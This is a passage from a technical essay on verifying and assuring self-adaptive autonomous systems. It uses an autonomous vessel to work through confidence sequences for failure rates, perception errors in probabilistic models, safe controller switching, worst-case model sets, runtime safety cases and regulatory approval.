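One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who bets against each candidate value q of the failure rate. The gambler starts with one coin and, before each encounter, uses the record so far to assign a probability to each possible outcome. After the encounter, the gambler's money is multiplied by the probability the gambler gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability that q gives to it.

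If q = 0.05 and the first prediction is 0.5, a failure multiplies the gambler's money by 0.5/0.05 = 10, and a safe passage multiplies it by 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53. If q is the true rate, the average factor is 0.05 · 10 + 0.95 · (0.5/0.95) = 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with one coin has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 coins. The manager can therefore reject every q against which the gambler has reached 20 coins, and the remaining values form the range.

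Here is how many visits each method needs to certify that p is below the vessel's limit of 0.062, if 5% of encounters fail throughout:

| Method | When the manager may check | Visits to N |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | once, at a time fixed in advance | 1,700 |
| Hoeffding | once, at a time fixed in advance | 13,100 |
| Hoeffding, shares of the error rate falling as 1/n² | after every visit | 96,500 |
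| Confidence sequence | after every visit | 6,200 |

The confidence sequence needs less than half as many visits as a single Hoeffding check, even though it allows unlimited checks. It uses the observed frequency, which Hoeffding's formula does not.

Kueffner and colleagues report a 50-fold average reduction in samples. They got this figure by comparing the method of Ashok and colleagues with whichever method did best on each benchmark. The best single new method reduced samples by a factor of nearly 40. A version of the older procedure with Clopper–Pearson ranges and a slower division of the error rate already reduced them by a factor of about eight, so only part of the gain comes from the confidence sequences.

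These guarantees assume that p never changes, and Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work. In the earlier record of 65 failures in 1,100 visits, p jumped from 0.05 to 0.15. The confidence sequence for that record gives a range of 0.036 to 0.090, which excludes the current value of 0.15.

### Perception errors in the model

A policy such as "slow down near traffic" works only if the vessel detects nearby traffic. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) includes a neural network's errors in the Markov chain. Its method, DeepDECS, which dates from 2022, first counts the network's errors on a test set.

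In their example, a network predicts whether a mobile robot is on a collision course with another machine. A quick check that the robot can also run during operation, such as whether the network is at least 80% confident, splits the 49,000 test inputs into two groups:

| Result of the check | On a collision course | Missed by the network | Not on a collision course | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
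| Passed | 2,482 | 7% | 26,361 | 5% |
| Failed | 3,139 | 11% | 17,018 | 50% |

DeepDECS adds the network's prediction and the result of the check to each state of the model, with probabilities taken from these counts. The controller may base its decisions on both but not on the true situation. The method then searches for controllers that meet the requirements, for instance by relying on predictions that pass the check and being more careful with the rest. DeepDECS also shows that if no controller could meet the requirements with perfect perception, none can with the network.

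On the vessel, perception errors show up as late detections. If a share l of ships is detected late, the earlier formula gives p = 0.32·l + 0.02·(1 − l), so the vessel meets its bound if l is at most 14%. Suppose the network detects 100 of 1,000 test ships late. The 95% range for l is then 8% to 12%, so the requirement appears to hold.

But l is an average, and the network may do much worse at long range. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, divide distance into bins and compute a Clopper–Pearson range for the detection probability in each, sharing the permitted error among the bins. They then widen each range by the amount the probability varies within the bin, which they estimate from a fitted curve. They prove that the resulting interval model bounds the real system's safety with the stated confidence, provided the curve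 doesn't understate the variation within any bin.

If late detections on the vessel vary from 5% at close range to 15% far away, the upper end for a single bin has to rise from 12% to 22%, which makes the worst-case failure probability 0.041. Narrower bins need less of this widening, but each contains fewer test images.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second and has to brake in time. Their bounds contained the true safety probability for every bin width they tried. Without the widening, the bounds contained it only when the bins were very narrow. The simulated detector followed the type of curve that the method fits, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen if a detector followed a different type of curve. They also applied the method to a real object detector in a driving simulator.

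A harder objection is that perception errors tend to repeat, whereas these models draw a new error at random in each step, given the state. Suppose the vessel's network misses 30% of ships at each look and has two looks before a detection counts as late. If the errors are independent, 9% of detections are late and the failure probability is 0.023. If the second look misses the same ships as the first, perhaps because they have grey hulls, 30% are late and the failure probability is 0.052. Engineers can model a shared cause separately if they know what it is, as Watson and colleagues do for bright and dark light.

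The test set must also resemble what the system encounters in operation. In an example from *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025), the network misses 5% of collision courses in the test set but 92% after the environment changes. In the paper's model, this lowers the probability of a collision-free step from 93.5% to 78.8%, below the required 90%.

Their system monitors the network's recent accuracy. If accuracy drops below 90%, the system retrains the network, measures its errors again and has PRISM select new controller settings. In two simulations of about 150,000 steps each, the robot completed 90.5% and 91.3% of steps safely. Without repair it completed 78.6% and 82.5%, worse than it did with random guesses. The repaired system met the requirement only on average, because each repair began after performance had dropped.

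The figures of 93.5% and 78.8% also seem to contain a modelling error. A model reproduces both exactly if it counts a collision whenever the robot waits for another robot and then finds it gone, because a variable still indicates a collision course. With that variable cleared, the same error rates give 98.7% and 79.1%. The mistake does no harm here because it makes the robot look less safe than it is, but a model checker would also have accepted a mistake that made the robot look safer.

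### Running and switching the verified controller

PRISM checks a description of the controller, but the software running on the vessel may differ from that description. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method for keeping the two consistent in adaptation loops. Engineers model the monitor, analyse, plan and execute steps as state machines with clocks, and a model checker proves properties such as the absence of deadlock. A "trusted virtual machine" then runs these models directly, without translating them into code.

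The evidence for the virtual machine is a large set of tests, which is weaker than a proof. ENTRUST also assumes that the system under control, including its low-level steering, already works correctly, which may not be true. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris whose requirements seemed satisfied in simulation, but experiments on a physical testbed then revealed limitations of the hardware.

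Switching between two controllers can be dangerous even if each is safe on its own. Suppose the vessel holds its course to pass ahead of a ferry, and halfway through the manager switches to slowing down, which leaves the vessel in the ferry's path. If 20% of encounters with such a switch end in failure, a voyage with the switch in its first encounter has a failure probability of 0.072, compared with 0.034 for holding course throughout and 0.020 for slowing down throughout.

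The manager can avoid this by waiting for clear water before it switches. Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues (2020) generalise the idea in *Dynamic Update of Discrete Event Controllers*. Engineers state what must hold during the transition, and an algorithm computes a controller that brings the system to a state where the specification can safely change. Rapid switching can also destabilise a system even if every controller is stable by itself, so control engineers often impose a minimum time between switches. The vessel would need such a rule if its estimate of p hovered around 0.062.

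A system that waits for a safe moment to switch may switch too late. The underwater vehicle in the ENTRUST paper has to stop if it finds no valid configuration within two seconds of a change in its sensors, which limits how far it can travel without proper measurements. Fan and Lin give their robot two copies of the software. One steers while the other retrains, and then they swap roles. The robot never has to pause, but until the swap it relies on the network that needed repair. If the retrained network isn't accurate enough, the robot keeps using the old one.

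The proof that a system can reach a safe switching point also relies on a model. If the ferry no longer moves as the model predicts, it may not reach clear water as planned.

### When every candidate model is wrong

A manager that doubts its model can keep several models and plan for the worst plausible one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They give each candidate model a prior weight, update the weights as data arrive, and derive upper bounds on the probability of harm under the true model. For these bounds, they assume that the true model is one of the candidates and starts with a positive weight.

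The reason is the same as for the gambler. If the true model starts with weight w, its weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 0.05·w. So, with 95% confidence, a manager that uses the highest harm probability among all models above this level will never underestimate the true harm probability.

Suppose the vessel's manager considers two models, p = 0.05 with a weight of 0.9 and p = 0.15 with a weight of 0.1, and drops the second if its weight falls below 0.005. If p is really 0.15, this will probably never happen, and the manager will keep planning for a failure probability of 0.070. If p is really 0.07, both models are wrong, but the first fits the data better, and the manager typically drops the second after about 120 encounters. The manager's bound then falls to 0.024, while the true failure probability is 0.034.

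Adding 0.07 to the list fixes this example, but it wouldn't help if the risk depended on something that no candidate includes, such as the tide.

Sets of distributions need a weaker assumption. An interval model requires only that the probabilities stay within their ranges at every step, so no particular candidate has to be right. Suppose that from clear water the vessel always has at most a 0.1 chance of meeting traffic and at least a 0.2 chance of arriving, and that no encounter carries a risk above 0.06. The failure probability is then at most 0.029, even if the risk varies with the tide and with how earlier encounters went. This bound requires neither a prior nor the Markov property. The catch-all state F enlarges the set further by allowing anything to happen with a small probability at each step.

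Using a set makes the result more cautious, and the set can still leave out the true probability. In holiday traffic, the chance of an encounter per step is 0.15, which is outside the set above.

It is also hard to confirm from data that a limit holds at every step. A record with 5% failures is consistent with a constant risk of 0.05, but also with a risk of 0.4 in one encounter out of ten and about 0.01 in the rest. If the dangerous encounters all occur near one port, a voyage there fails with probability 0.17, and no one can detect this from a log that omits the location.

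### Safety cases completed in operation

No calculation can establish all six premises, so engineers have to argue for them. A document that sets out such an argument is called an assurance case, or a safety case if it concerns safety. It breaks a claim such as "the vessel is acceptably safe" into smaller claims and links each one to evidence, such as a proof or a test report.

ENTRUST produces part of this document during operation. Before deployment, the engineers write an incomplete argument from the evidence they already have, for instance that the underwater vehicle can always reach its fail-safe mode. They leave placeholders for claims that depend on future conditions, such as the claim that the vehicle takes at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres. After each reconfiguration, the system fills the placeholders with new verification results. It keeps every version so that an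 auditor can later see why the vehicle chose a configuration. A human supervisor can approve major changes before they take effect.

Weyns and colleagues call the continuing process "perpetual assurances" and expect people to supply some of the evidence. They also require evidence about the process, so a model checker would need to be certified for use on board.

Automation helps most where the argument is already strongest. A PRISM result can fill the placeholder for "the model meets the bound of 0.03", but no tool can produce the evidence for "the model represents every situation that matters". The case could at least connect each premise to something the vessel can observe, such as a change alarm, an entry into the state F, or the age of the perception tests. If one of these indicated a problem, the vessel would withdraw the claim and start its fallback, even if PRISM still reported success.

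Loba and colleagues want carmakers to develop the safety argument together with the vehicle and to maintain it after deployment. They warn against collecting evidence first and building the argument around whatever is available, a bias they link to serious incidents in aviation. The safety argument for an adaptive system is prone to the same bias, because the system produces a lot of data on ordinary encounters and hardly any on rare ones.

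### Approval of systems that change themselves

International regulation already requires a safety argument for the type approval of automated vehicles, as Loba and colleagues note. Whether the approval remains valid after a change depends mainly on whether the manufacturer described the change beforehand. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates for road vehicles, requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects an approved system. If it does, they may need to have the approval extended. The regulation was written for updates that a manufacturer issues, and it fits less well when a vehicle re-estimates its own probabilities.

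Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system may continue to learn without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and included them in the technical documentation. But the Act leaves most of the rules for cars, aircraft and ships to other legislation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can authorise a plan for future changes together with a medical device. British drone rules, which the ENTRUST paper cites, had earlier permitted self-adaptation in functions such as collision avoidance for aircraft of up to 20 kilograms, as long as the operator could see the aircraft.

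Under rules of this kind, the vessel's engineers could probably get approval for a manager that updates p within a stated range and chooses between holding course and slowing down, because they can test and document both manoeuvres. They would be very unlikely to get approval for a manoeuvre that the manager generates after encountering its first half-submerged container. But they could describe in advance how the manager responds to any unknown object: it adds a state, counts that state as certain failure, and uses an approved fallback until people have reviewed the new model.
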